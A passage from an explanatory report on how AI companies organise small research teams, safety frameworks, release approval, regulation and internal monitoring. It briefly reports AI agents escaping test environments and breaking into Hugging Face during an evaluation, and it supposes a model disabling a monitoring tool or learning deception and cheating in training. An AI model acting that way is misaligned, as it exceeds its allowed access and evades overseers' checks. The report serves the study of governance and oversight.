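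Meta dropped the plan, so nobody found out whether the smaller teams would have coped. According to Gergely, some teams did lose 30% to 40% of their members and struggled with the remaining work. But Meta's experience is better evidence against rapid cuts than against small teams, because those teams had suddenly lost colleagues, including people who knew systems that nobody else understood. The Cowork team was small from the start and built its own system, so it was less likely to have this problem.

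Gergely also points out that a healthy rota for dealing with urgent faults needs at least six engineers, so a team of three to five is too small to run one. If one member of a five-person team is on holiday, another is ill and a third has an appointment, two people have to do everything. A research team has the same problem when a training run fails at night, and agents don't remove it. They can watch the run and fix routine faults, but someone has to be available when a decision could waste a week of computing.

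While Meta was planning to need fewer people, it was also moving thousands of employees into Applied AI, a division it created in 2026 to train models and get them into products faster. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) puts the division's size at 6,500 people, while Tronco reports that Meta reassigned roughly 7,000. Many were experienced engineers who ended up labelling data. Some called the unit "the gulag", and in June one employee interrupted a livestream, open to thousands of staff, to insult an executive. Meta's chief technology officer called the reorganisation "atrocious".

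The size of the unit shows that agents, like TBD Lab, depend on the work of many other people. Counting only the small team that uses or designs a model overstates how much labour AI saves, at least while the company is still building the model. Once the model is finished, many teams can use it.

Meta had also hoped that a flatter organisation would make decisions faster. The May layoffs fell disproportionately on managers, and some former managers joined Applied AI as ordinary engineers. By September, Meta was asking engineers in that division to consider managing teams again, though it left the choice to them. Agents had evidently not removed the need for people to set priorities and settle disputes. It is hard to know how much of that need came from the agents' extra output and how much from putting thousands of unwilling people into a new division with too few managers.

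## Who decides whether a small team's model may be released?

A small team at Meta, Google, Microsoft or OpenAI can build and test a frontier model, but it needs approval to release one from senior executives or a company-wide body. Each company has published a safety framework that sets out which dangerous abilities it tests for and what must be in place before release. The current ones are Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI has said it will revise.

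These rules work best for a large model with a planned launch. Small teams often make other things, such as a prototype for colleagues, a model to publish with a paper, or a component for the company's main model.

### From the team's own tests to the public

Suppose a team of ten has further trained its company's main model to find security flaws in software and wants to offer the resulting model to customers.

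The team can decide on its own how to train the model, which faults to fix and whether to give up. It can also run its own safety tests, but it may not see all of the company's. Meta keeps some tests of dangerous abilities away from the people who train its models. If they knew the questions, they might tune the model to them, even by accident, and a good score would no longer mean much.

Someone also has to notice that the safety framework applies. Meta's framework covers general-purpose models that are likely to be more capable in a dangerous area than its existing ones, or that took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, decides doubtful cases. But the group can only decide cases it hears about, and the team is usually the first to know that its model has become unexpectedly good at something.

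The company then assesses the model against the framework. To test hacking ability, Meta starts with simple challenges, such as breaking into a single vulnerable machine, and gives the model ten attempts at each. If the model solves fewer than 75% in every category, Meta rates its hacking risk "moderate or lower". The test is sensitive because a model that succeeded in only 13% of single attempts would reach 75% if all the challenges were equally hard and the attempts independent (1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75).

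The team's model would almost certainly exceed that mark. Meta would then treat it as high-risk and hold back the release until it had run harder tests, such as an attack on a simulated corporate network with standard defences. The chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk set the risk level. The team can explain its own results and dispute the officers' findings, but has no say in the rating.

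The model then goes through a company-wide review. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group receives a report on what the model can do and, if the model crosses a danger threshold, a second report on the safeguards. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or propose stronger safeguards or a narrower release. The team could speed up the process by proposing a narrow release itself, for example to a few security companies that OpenAI has vetted.

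Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, while applications built on those models go through separate reviews, according to Google (2026). A small product team that uses an approved model, as NotebookLM's did, therefore needs a review for its product but not for the model.

At most of these companies, executives make the final decision. At Microsoft, they receive a written case that the remaining risk is low or medium, that the benefits outweigh it, and that the company can deploy the model securely. They must also judge whether staff made an honest attempt to find out everything the model can do. This check is sensible because a team can make a model look safe by testing it badly.

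Monitoring continues after release. Microsoft repeats its first round of tests at least every six months, because new tools and further training can make an old model more capable. Meta updates its published safety report after a major incident. Google sends any important change in its safety argument back for review. The team probably knows best why its model is misbehaving and can work on a fix, but it can't relax the conditions of release on its own.

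### Who can say no?

The table compares the four companies' rules. A chief executive can presumably overrule almost anyone in practice, so the fourth row covers only powers the companies have put in writing.

| | Meta | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk | Chief AI officer and director of alignment and risk | Internal experts, with outside ones as needed | Internal experts, with outside ones as needed | Safety Advisory Group, from staff reports |
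| Who advises | Research and product teams, and other reviewers as needed | Legal, compliance and safety reviewers | Staff who write the recommendation | Safety Advisory Group |
| Who decides | Chief AI officer or director of alignment and risk | An unnamed "governance function"; the Launch Review forum approves releases | Executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | Company leadership |
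| Who can overrule | Board oversees, with no stated power to block a release | Not stated | Board and internal audit oversee, with no stated power to block a release | A board committee can delay a release |
| Use inside the company | Regular risk assessments | Approval for high-risk uses only | Testing from pre-training onwards, but no separate approval | Significant new agents, and any model at the highest risk level |

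Meta's arrangement is the most unusual, because its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, can approve a model's release and also leads TBD Lab, the team that builds Meta's main models. The director of alignment and risk works under him. One passage of Meta's framework allows either of them to approve a model, but elsewhere the framework requires the chief AI officer's approval.

This lets Wang order his own team to fix a problem immediately, and the framework obliges him to give the director enough staff, money and compute. But he is also judging his own work, often when a launch is close. Meta's mandatory risk review of all new launches may act as a second check, though the framework doesn't explain what happens if the review conflicts with Wang's decision. Staff reports of rule breaches go to Wang as well as to the director and an internal governance team. Meta could improve on this by requiring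 the director's agreement to every release and having the director report to someone other than Wang.

Meta dated the current framework 7 April 2026 and announced it the next day, when it released Muse Spark, along with a safety report on the model (Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026)). A model now counts as high-risk if it could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, where previously it had to "uniquely enable" one, so more models will probably trigger the rules. But Meta also changed its response to the highest level of risk from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", which leaves more room to continue development.

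Google discloses the least about who decides. Its framework refers repeatedly to "the appropriate governance function" and describes the company's governance in a single paragraph. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter review, describes this section as thin and notes that the company still relies on its own judgement, with limited outside accountability. The framework doesn't specify whether Koray Kavukcuoglu, who is responsible for Gemini's release dates, also has a vote on whether Gemini is safe enough.

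Microsoft more clearly separates building a model from approving its release. Executives responsible for AI governance "or their delegates" make the decision, and experts outside the development team choose whether to bring in external testers. The weakness is that a delegate could be fairly junior and find it hard to refuse someone as senior as Mustafa Suleyman.

OpenAI's leaders can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, but a board committee can delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved, according to OpenAI (2025). This is the clearest written check on executives at any of the four companies, but it is only useful if the committee hears about a problem in time, and part-time directors depend on staff to tell them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, though OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin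 (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*).

In November 2026 OpenAI also began letting staff from four outside organisations, including the evaluators METR and Apollo Research, work inside the company to assess its models and safeguards. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Outside assessors can influence a release without having a veto, because executives may be reluctant to release a model if they expect a critical report.

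The decision can also depend on what competitors do. If another company has already released an equally dangerous model with weaker protections, Google may take this as a reason to think its own release would add little risk. OpenAI allows itself to lower its safeguards in that situation, but only if it announces the change, stays more protective than the other company and doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. A small team's model could therefore fail one review and pass a later one without having changed.

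### The law deals with the company

The main AI safety laws place duties on the company that develops or supplies a model, however it organises its research. If a team breaks the law, the regulator will pursue the company, even if the company promised the team complete freedom.

At OpenAI, this responsibility can lie with people far removed from those who do the work. The *Frontier Governance Framework* makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with California's law and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible in the European Union. If ten researchers in San Francisco build a model for worldwide release, the Irish company's board is responsible for overseeing its risks in the EU, though the directors may never have met the team.

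The EU AI Act has placed duties on suppliers of general-purpose models since August 2025. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Suppliers of such models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

The safety chapter of the Act's voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these duties. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code in 2025. Meta declined, but the Act still applies to it.

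The safety chapter requires a company to assign responsibility for risk at every level. Someone must oversee the whole process, someone must own and manage each risk, others must support and monitor that work, and someone must check independently that it is adequate. The company must also give these people enough staff, money and compute. A research team could own the risks of its model, but it could not credibly provide the independent check too. An autonomous lab can therefore comply with the code if the company keeps some safety roles outside the lab.

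Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine a supplier up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). In early December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, after both companies disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments.

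California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and release a public report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

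Most models that a small team trains from scratch are far below these thresholds. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token, so a model with 10 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, needs about 6 × 10²² calculations, less than a hundredth of the European threshold. K2-Horizon's largest model would have needed at most about 4 × 10²⁵ before post-training. That upper estimate is above the European threshold but below California's.

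The security model in the example is different because the team started from the company's main model. California's law counts both the original training and later changes toward its threshold. If the main model was already over the threshold, so is the team's version, even if the extra training took only an afternoon.

The federal government's role is less settled. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order says it creates no licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that one exists in practice. Also in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which were available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial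 release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. By early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

Such a wait would matter most to a team that releases often. Meta released its four Muse Spark models about seven weeks apart on average, so 30 days of government access before each release would take up more than half the time between them. The team could keep working on the next version, but it would wait longer to learn how customers used the last one.

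### A prototype that colleagues start to use

A research prototype can come into wide use inside a company without anyone deciding to deploy it. For example, a researcher uses it to fix some code, a few colleagues ask for access, and someone connects it to the company's code repository. A month later, hundreds of people depend on it, and there has been no launch to review.

Google DeepMind requires approval only for "high-risk" internal uses of its most capable models, such as building security systems or automating AI research. It requires safeguards against people misusing a model to attack others only when it releases the model outside the company. It considers background checks and access restrictions enough to prevent such misuse by its own staff. This approach is reasonable for a chatbot that drafts emails, but someone still has to notice when colleagues start using the same model to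 write security software, because that use may need approval.

OpenAI applies its framework to significant agents that only its staff use, if they are a substantial advance on earlier ones. Meta counts internal use as a form of deployment and regularly assesses its risks, but publishes a full safety report only when it releases a model outside the company. Microsoft starts testing its most advanced models during pre-training, which should catch dangerous ones early. However, its framework doesn't specify who must agree before staff start using its most advanced models.

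OpenAI found a gap of this kind in 2026. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated its monitoring on the internal work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run or other use of models with tools. A small team running an unusual experiment could easily have gone unmonitored.

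The company then paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. For models above a certain ability, it now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

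The rules are even stricter for GPT-6 Astra, the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for its hacking ability (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*). Any use of Astra with tools requires monitoring, and in August many research jobs that used it were still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety research first. Even a team that had chosen its own topic and methods could be unable to run its experiments for weeks.

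Monitoring also uses about 20% as much compute as the work it covers. If a team has 1,000 chips for running models and must use some of them for monitoring, only about 833 are left for its research (1,000/1.2). The team then has a reason to describe its work as too minor to monitor. A company can remove that incentive by supplying the monitoring chips from a central pool.

The law may also have a gap. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) notes that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission might have no power over a dangerous experiment until the company puts the model on the market.

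### Publishing the weights

An open-weight release lets anyone download the numbers that a model learned in training. The company can't take them back or watch how people use the model, and users can train it further to remove its safeguards.

A research team that is free to publish its work might assume that it can also release a model's weights, because academic researchers often put a model online with the paper that describes it. The company should state in advance whether the right to publish a paper includes the right to release the weights.

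All four frameworks treat openness as relevant to a model's risk but respond to it differently. OpenAI counts the release of an existing model's weights as a significant change that can require a new assessment. Microsoft repeats its deeper tests if users become able to fine-tune a released model. Before an open release, Meta trains the model further in the dangerous subject to estimate how capable someone else could make it. Meta also updates its published report if a closed model becomes open.

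Google recommends strict protection against theft of the weights for its most dangerous models, but it can accept less if it judges that the benefits of an open release outweigh the risks. This exception is logical, since weights that anyone can download don't need protection from theft. But it leaves an irreversible decision to an unnamed group of people, who must weigh benefits that are very hard to measure.

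Refusals are a much weaker protection once a model's weights are open. Meta's framework gives an example of an acceptable result: a model that answers safely on at least 80% of dangerous biology questions, and on at least 40% when users try typical tricks to get round its refusals. A trick could therefore work up to 60% of the time. At that rate, someone who made three independent attempts would have about a 94% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.4³), though the answer might not be accurate or useful. Meta could notice repeated attempts on its own service and close the account, but it would not see them if someone ran the open weights elsewhere.

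The safety of an open release depends mostly on what the model can do, and tests can underestimate that. OpenAI treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. A company can respond by adding protections if the model is closed, but it needs to leave a wide safety margin before releasing an open one, and a small team that wants to publish has little reason to argue for that margin.

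### A component for another team's model

The hardest case may be when the small team never releases anything itself but gives the flagship team a specialist version of the main model to merge with others. The specialist version might not need a release review because only colleagues receive it. The merged model might not get a full review because it looks like an update to a model the company has already approved.

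Each company has a rule for deciding when a changed model needs new tests:

| Company | What triggers a new assessment | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | A substantial increase in training compute, a higher risk level, or a material gain in a dangerous ability | Changes that staff wrongly judge to be minor, which keep the old risk level |
| Google | New abilities or better performance that could undermine the earlier safety argument | A dangerous skill that general tests don't measure |
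| Microsoft | Fine-tuning that takes more than a third of the base model's compute, or a material change in a released model's risk | A large gain from a small amount of training |
| OpenAI | An update with an "unexpectedly significant" gain in ability | A gain that the developers expected |

Microsoft's compute rule is easy to apply, but a lot of work falls below its threshold. For an outside model whose training compute is unknown, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ calculations. If each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, a team with 1,000 chips would have to train continuously for about 96 days to reach it. A few days of reinforcement learning on hacking tasks could make a model much more dangerous while using far less compute. The change may still trigger Microsoft's other rules, especially if the company has already released the model, but those rules depend on someone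 recognising that the risk has changed.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose a company retests a model only when its score on a hacking test rises by more than five points, and five teams each contribute a component that adds four points. If the company compares each version with the one before, it never retests, even though the score has risen by 20 points. Google DeepMind avoids this by comparing a new version with the last one that went through a full assessment. With that rule, the second component would trigger a retest because it brings the total rise to eight points.

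Components can be dangerous together even if each is harmless alone. One team might teach a version of a model to recognise flaws in software, and another might teach a second version to work for hours with tools and recover from its mistakes. Neither version could carry out a serious attack, but the merged model might. Tests on the separate versions would not reveal this, so the company has to test the merged model.

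Fully testing every merged model is hard because merging can take only minutes, so a flagship team could easily produce dozens of combinations in a week. It can run automated tests on all of them and save the slow work with human experts for the one it plans to release. The small team should hand over its component with a description of the training tasks and any worrying behaviour it saw. Otherwise the flagship team may not think to test for an ability it didn't know the small team had added.

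## Do autonomous teams make safety failures more or less likely?

An autonomous team can respond to a problem faster than a large department, because the people who notice it work beside the person who can fix it. But that person also has a deadline and may not know what the other teams are doing. Autonomy therefore probably makes safety failures more likely unless someone outside the team checks its work and can delay a release. The evidence is indirect, because nobody appears to have compared the safety records of AI companies that organise their research differently. Some of the best evidence comes from spaceflight and banking.

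### The case for small teams

In a small team with one leader, everyone knows who is responsible, which isn't always so in a large company. In 2025 a former OpenAI employee told the newsletter Obsolete that details of safety procedures had been "very siloed" even for staff, who could not easily find out what the company had promised or "who was working on it". A named leader would have solved part of that problem, but dividing the company into more teams could have made it worse, since each would have had its own procedures.

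In a small team, a researcher's warning passes through fewer managers before it reaches the top. If it has to pass through four managers, and each passes on 80% of the warnings they receive, it has only a 41% chance of reaching the top (0.8⁴). With one manager, the chance is 80%. However, the leader of a small team may also be responsible for the release that the warning would delay, which gives them a reason to dismiss it.

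A company can also limit access to a dangerous model more easily if few people work on it. If each person with access had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the model in a given year, the yearly risk of a leak would be about 1% with ten people and 63% with a thousand. The engineers who run the company's chips and storage may also have access, so counting only the team could understate the risk. Restricting access also leaves fewer people to notice if the model behaves strangely.

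Safety researchers can also benefit from autonomy, since they may need to pursue a concern that no product team wants to hear about. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of its compute to a new team, Superalignment, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. The company dissolved the team in May 2024 after both its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved another safety team, AGI Readiness, that October, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026).

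A company can withdraw a safety team's autonomy as easily as any other team's, and if it does, it may lose the people most likely to object to a release. In April 2026 OpenAI started a fellowship for outside researchers to do independent safety work at the company. Fellows don't depend on OpenAI for a career, but they need its permission to study its models.

### The case against

The most obvious danger is that each team judges the safety of its own work while trying to meet its own deadline. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) quotes Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, as saying that "most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts". He also said that Meta judged its product teams partly on how quickly they launched products. AI researchers who want a high benchmark score are in a similar position. Even honest researchers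 can get a safety decision wrong, because people who have spent months on a model tend to read an ambiguous test result as harmless.

Separate teams can also make decisions that are each reasonable but dangerous together. Two teams might each run a risky experiment because they expect the company's monitoring staff to catch any trouble, but the staff can only watch one experiment properly. Neither team would see the problem from its own plan.

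Lessons from failures tend to stay in the team that learned them. If a team finds that its model has learned to cheat on a practice task, it can fix the task and move on. Other teams may be using the same task, but writing a report for them takes a day and doesn't help the team meet its own deadline. Even someone who wants to pass on a warning may not know where to send it. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports that one Meta employee repeatedly tried to reach certain teams about a problem, then discovered that Meta had disbanded them. Moderating posts is very different from testing AI models, but people doing either job need to know whom to contact about a problem.

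Finally, there are too few safety specialists to give every team the full range of expertise. Zico Kolter, a member of OpenAI's board, said about 200 people worked on safety there, according to *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, an update on Elon Musk's legal battle with the company. They worked in separate groups, including ones for guardrails and evaluations, preparedness, and alignment. If a company divided 1,000 researchers into 100 teams and shared 200 safety staff equally among them, each team would get two. If both were experts on guardrails, the team would have nobody to judge whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon.

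### An illustration: ten teams and one reviewer

In an example with invented numbers, ten teams each release a model, and each team has an independent 5% chance of missing a serious problem in its model. The chance that no team misses one is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one team does is about 40%.

The 40% chance of at least one miss comes from the number of models, not from the teams' autonomy. A central safety team that checked all ten models would face the same chance if it had an independent 5% chance of missing a problem in each. But a central team's mistakes are more likely to be linked, because it uses the same tests on every model. If its mistakes were fully linked, it would have a 5% chance of missing a problem in all ten models and a 95% chance of missing none.

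Both arrangements let through an average of 0.5 faulty models. The autonomous teams would fail more often but on a smaller scale, which may be preferable if the company can repair a fault after release. If even one miss could cause a catastrophe, the central team's 5% chance of a miss is much better than the autonomous teams' 40% chance of at least one.

A company gains more by having both team testing and central review, but how much more depends on how well the reviewer can find problems that the teams' tests can't. If a central reviewer catches 80% of the problems that the teams miss, the risk for each model falls from 5% to 1%, and the chance of at least one miss among the ten falls to about 10%. But if the reviewer mostly rereads the teams' own test results and catches only 20% of what they missed, the chance is still about a third.

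The reviewer also has to keep up with the cases it receives. If it can handle four cases a month and receives five, the backlog grows by one each month. After a year, 12 cases are waiting, and a new one has to wait three months. A team that releases a model every seven weeks, as Meta did with Muse Spark, will look for a way to avoid the review. It might describe a new model as a minor update, or let colleagues use it without calling this a launch.

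Once one case in five avoids review, the reviewer receives only four a month and the backlog stops growing, so the process would look stable to an executive who looks only at the queue. But with two of the ten models unchecked, the chance of at least one miss rises from 10% to 17%. It would be higher still if the teams that avoided review were the ones in the greatest hurry, which seems likely.

Raising the reviewer's capacity to exactly five cases a month would not be enough, because cases arrive unevenly and some take longer than others. In a simple queueing model with random arrivals and review times, a reviewer who can handle four cases a month takes an average of one month to finish each case, including the wait, if three arrive per month, and half a month if two arrive. To finish cases that quickly, the reviewer has to be idle about half the time, which an executive looking for savings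 may well see as a reason to cut the post.

### Meta's answer to slow reviews

Meta has responded to slow reviews by automating many of them. Allyn and Bond, working from internal documents, reported that it began doing this for changes to Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp in the spring of 2025. Until then, human assessors had to approve a change before Meta could release it to billions of users. The new system was to cover up to 90% of risk assessments. The product team fills in a questionnaire and, in most cases, immediately receives an automated decision that lists the risks and the requirements for addressing them. The team then confirms for itself that it has met those requirements.

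People still review some projects, including those with new kinds of risk, but no longer by default. Meta said it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and auditing the results, but the documents showed it was considering automated reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. A former executive said that launching more products with less scrutiny "means you're creating higher risks". Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for ten years, thought automation could reduce duplicated work, as long as people also checked the automated systems.

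The campaign group EPIC objected that a risk assessment needs expertise from several disciplines and an understanding of who will use a product and how (*Does Meta Care About User Safety*). Meta's questionnaire has a related weakness because it relies on the team's description of its own product. A team probably won't mention a risk it hasn't thought of, so the automated system may miss it, whereas an experienced assessor might have asked about it.

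Meta's reviews mostly covered product features, not frontier models. Still, the change to them is the clearest documented case of a large AI developer moving risk decisions from separate assessors to the teams that build the product. Decisions about products in the European Union were to stay with Meta's headquarters in Ireland, so the company could have compared the two systems, but it does not appear to have published a comparison.

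In October 2025, Meta cut risk staff in the same week that it cut research jobs in its AI division. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* reports more than 100 risk job cuts, while Shibu's *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (2025) reports an unspecified number. The cuts included some of the people who managed product risk programmes, according to GRC Report's *Meta Cuts Roles in Risk Division as Automation Expands Across Workforce*. Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy and compliance officer for products, told staff that automation had produced "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes" and that the company needed fewer people in some roles.

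Protti could be right. Radical Compliance found it plausible that Meta had simply replaced a disorderly manual process with a better one, and noted that the parts of his memo that were public referred to automation, not AI. The affected teams also appeared to be responsible for complying with the $5 billion privacy settlement that Meta reached with the US Federal Trade Commission in 2019. The settlement requires independent audits every other year until 2039, so outsiders will still check Meta's privacy work.

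By 2026, Meta also had a backlog in code review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Nagappan, 2026) reports that the number of code changes per developer had risen by 51% in a year, mostly because of AI agents, and that a smaller share of changes was getting a timely review. Meta's solution was RADAR, a system that estimates the risk of each change and approves those that pass a series of automated checks. It had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and put about 331,000 of them into use.

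Changes that went through RADAR caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes. RADAR selects low-risk changes, though, so they should have caused fewer incidents under any system. Reserving human reviewers for the riskiest cases makes sense for AI models too, but it would be much harder to do. Meta can learn which code changes are risky from an enormous number of past ones, and it can usually undo a bad change. A company has far fewer frontier model releases to learn from, and it can't take back a model's weights once it has published them.

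Meta's experience with content moderation in 2026 also suggests that good average results can hide failures in difficult cases. According to Dupré, Meta said its newer AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human moderators and found 10% more violations. Employees complained that AI often misunderstood nuance, especially in languages other than English, and that some teams had shrunk by half. Both accounts could be accurate if AI does better on the many simple posts and worse on the few hard ones. In safety reviews, the most important model to assess correctly may be an unusual one.

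### Central safety teams and embedded specialists

A company can put its safety specialists in a central safety team that works outside the model-building teams and assesses all of the company's models. Alternatively, it can embed them in a model-building team, where they report to that team's leader.

| | Central safety team | Embedded safety staff |
|---|---|---|
| When they learn of a problem | Often late, when a team submits its model | Early, while the team is still training it |
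| What they can compare | All of the company's models | Their own team's model |
| Who decides their pay and promotion | An executive outside the team | The leader who wants to release the model |
| Rare expertise | One biologist can advise every team | Most teams will have no biologist |
| Most likely failure | A backlog that teams avoid | A specialist who gives way to colleagues |

Safety specialists embedded in a research team can prevent problems that a central team would catch only later. An embedded specialist who notices a training task that rewards deception can have it removed the same day, whereas a central reviewer might not find the resulting behaviour until months later, when fixing it would mean repeating part of the training. But an embedded specialist who wants to stop a release has to oppose their own boss and disappoint close colleagues.

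A company can place safety specialists in the teams while a central head of safety hires them, sets their pay and hears their objections. The specialists still get early access to the work, and they face less pressure from the team. This takes more people, however, because the company still needs a central group for rare expertise and for risks that involve several teams. OpenAI's changes in 2026 show that the arrangement also depends heavily on who the head of safety reports to.

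### OpenAI's preparedness team

In July 2026 Zeff reported in *WIRED* that OpenAI had put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice-president of research and safety. aidatumpoint notes in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* that Glaese reported to Mark Chen, the chief research officer. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head.

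Chen told staff that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them more often, which created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Critics replied that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay a product, according to The Next Web. Both had a point, since these are the main advantage and the main drawback of embedding safety staff.

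OpenAI's preparedness team assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In July the company still had a head of preparedness, hired earlier that year (Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (2026)). In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. Its work had gone to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biological risks and for hacking. Constantin noted that nobody appeared to have lost a job.

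OpenAI reportedly described the change as part of "streamlining" before selling shares to the public. Its president, Greg Brockman, said the company needed stronger safeguards because its technology had advanced, and that safety and security staff would now work more closely with the people who do research and build models (CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*).

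On 18 August OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that the leaders of research on hacking, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI all reported to Jain. Engadget corrected its article and apologised, saying it now understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer headed the team (Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026)). The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

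Much of this dispute is about what counts as a team. Neither side denies that different senior people are responsible for different dangers. For safety, it matters more whether anyone has the time and authority to consider those dangers together. OpenAI says Jain does, but she is also responsible for the company's other safety work. Constantin concluded that "no single team now holds the whole picture". If an AI agent broke into a laboratory's computers to obtain a dangerous biological design, that would concern both the hacking and the biology specialists, and each group might expect the other to test for it.

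Some critics saw the change to the preparedness team as a sign that OpenAI was putting growth before safety, partly because so many senior safety staff had left. One person told the Financial Times of "a bubbling sense of anxiety" among employees about the company's focus. The timing also looked bad, because the change came only weeks after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. That order of events means the change could not have caused the break-in, and none of these reports attributes the incident to how OpenAI organised its teams.

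David Robinson, who led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule when he resigned that autumn. He thought AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" (The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026)). In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he wrote that OpenAI releases products, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards, an approach that "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026)). OpenAI answered that it keeps strengthening its safety measures.

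Robinson was unusually well placed to see how OpenAI prepared its launches, though he was only one employee. If he is right, having safety staff report to a different executive will achieve little by itself. The staff would also need enough time before each launch to find problems and enough authority to postpone it.

### What NASA learned from Columbia

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and struck its left wing. Engineers wanted photographs of the wing in orbit to check it for damage, but managers did not obtain them. Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

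The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported in August 2003 that foam had come off on more than 80% of the flights for which NASA had pictures. Because the earlier shuttles had returned safely, managers had come to regard foam loss as a maintenance problem. Safety staff attended the meetings about the foam strike but did not independently challenge the managers. NASA's safety organisation also depended on funding from the programmes it was supposed to oversee.

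The board recommended an independent technical authority for the shuttle. Only this authority would grant exceptions to technical requirements. It would also decide which events counted as abnormal and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA's headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have "no connection to or responsibility for schedule or program cost".

The power to decide what counts as abnormal is the easiest of these to overlook, because people investigate a result only after someone decides it is strange. If a model disables a monitoring tool during one test in 200, its developers may blame a badly written test, particularly if earlier models did the same and caused no harm. An independent reviewer could make the same mistake, but would not have to delay their own launch to investigate.

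The shuttle programme was a huge organisation with many layers of management, so Columbia is not evidence against small teams. If anything, it supports the claim that warnings get lost as they pass up through those layers. It also shows that a company can employ plenty of safety staff and get little benefit if they depend on the people they are meant to check. NASA had a design rule against shedding foam, so it was clear what counted as an exception. AI companies have fewer settled standards, so an independent authority would have more to argue about.

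### Three lines of defence

In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), the AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett explained how an AI company could build in this kind of independence. He adapted a risk management model common in banking and other industries.

In the three lines of defense model, the first line is the research and product teams, who create the risks and are responsible for managing them day to day. The second line is specialists in risk, compliance and safety, who advise the first line and challenge its decisions. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board of directors. Schuett argued that the model could expose gaps in risk coverage and give the board better information than it would get from managers alone.

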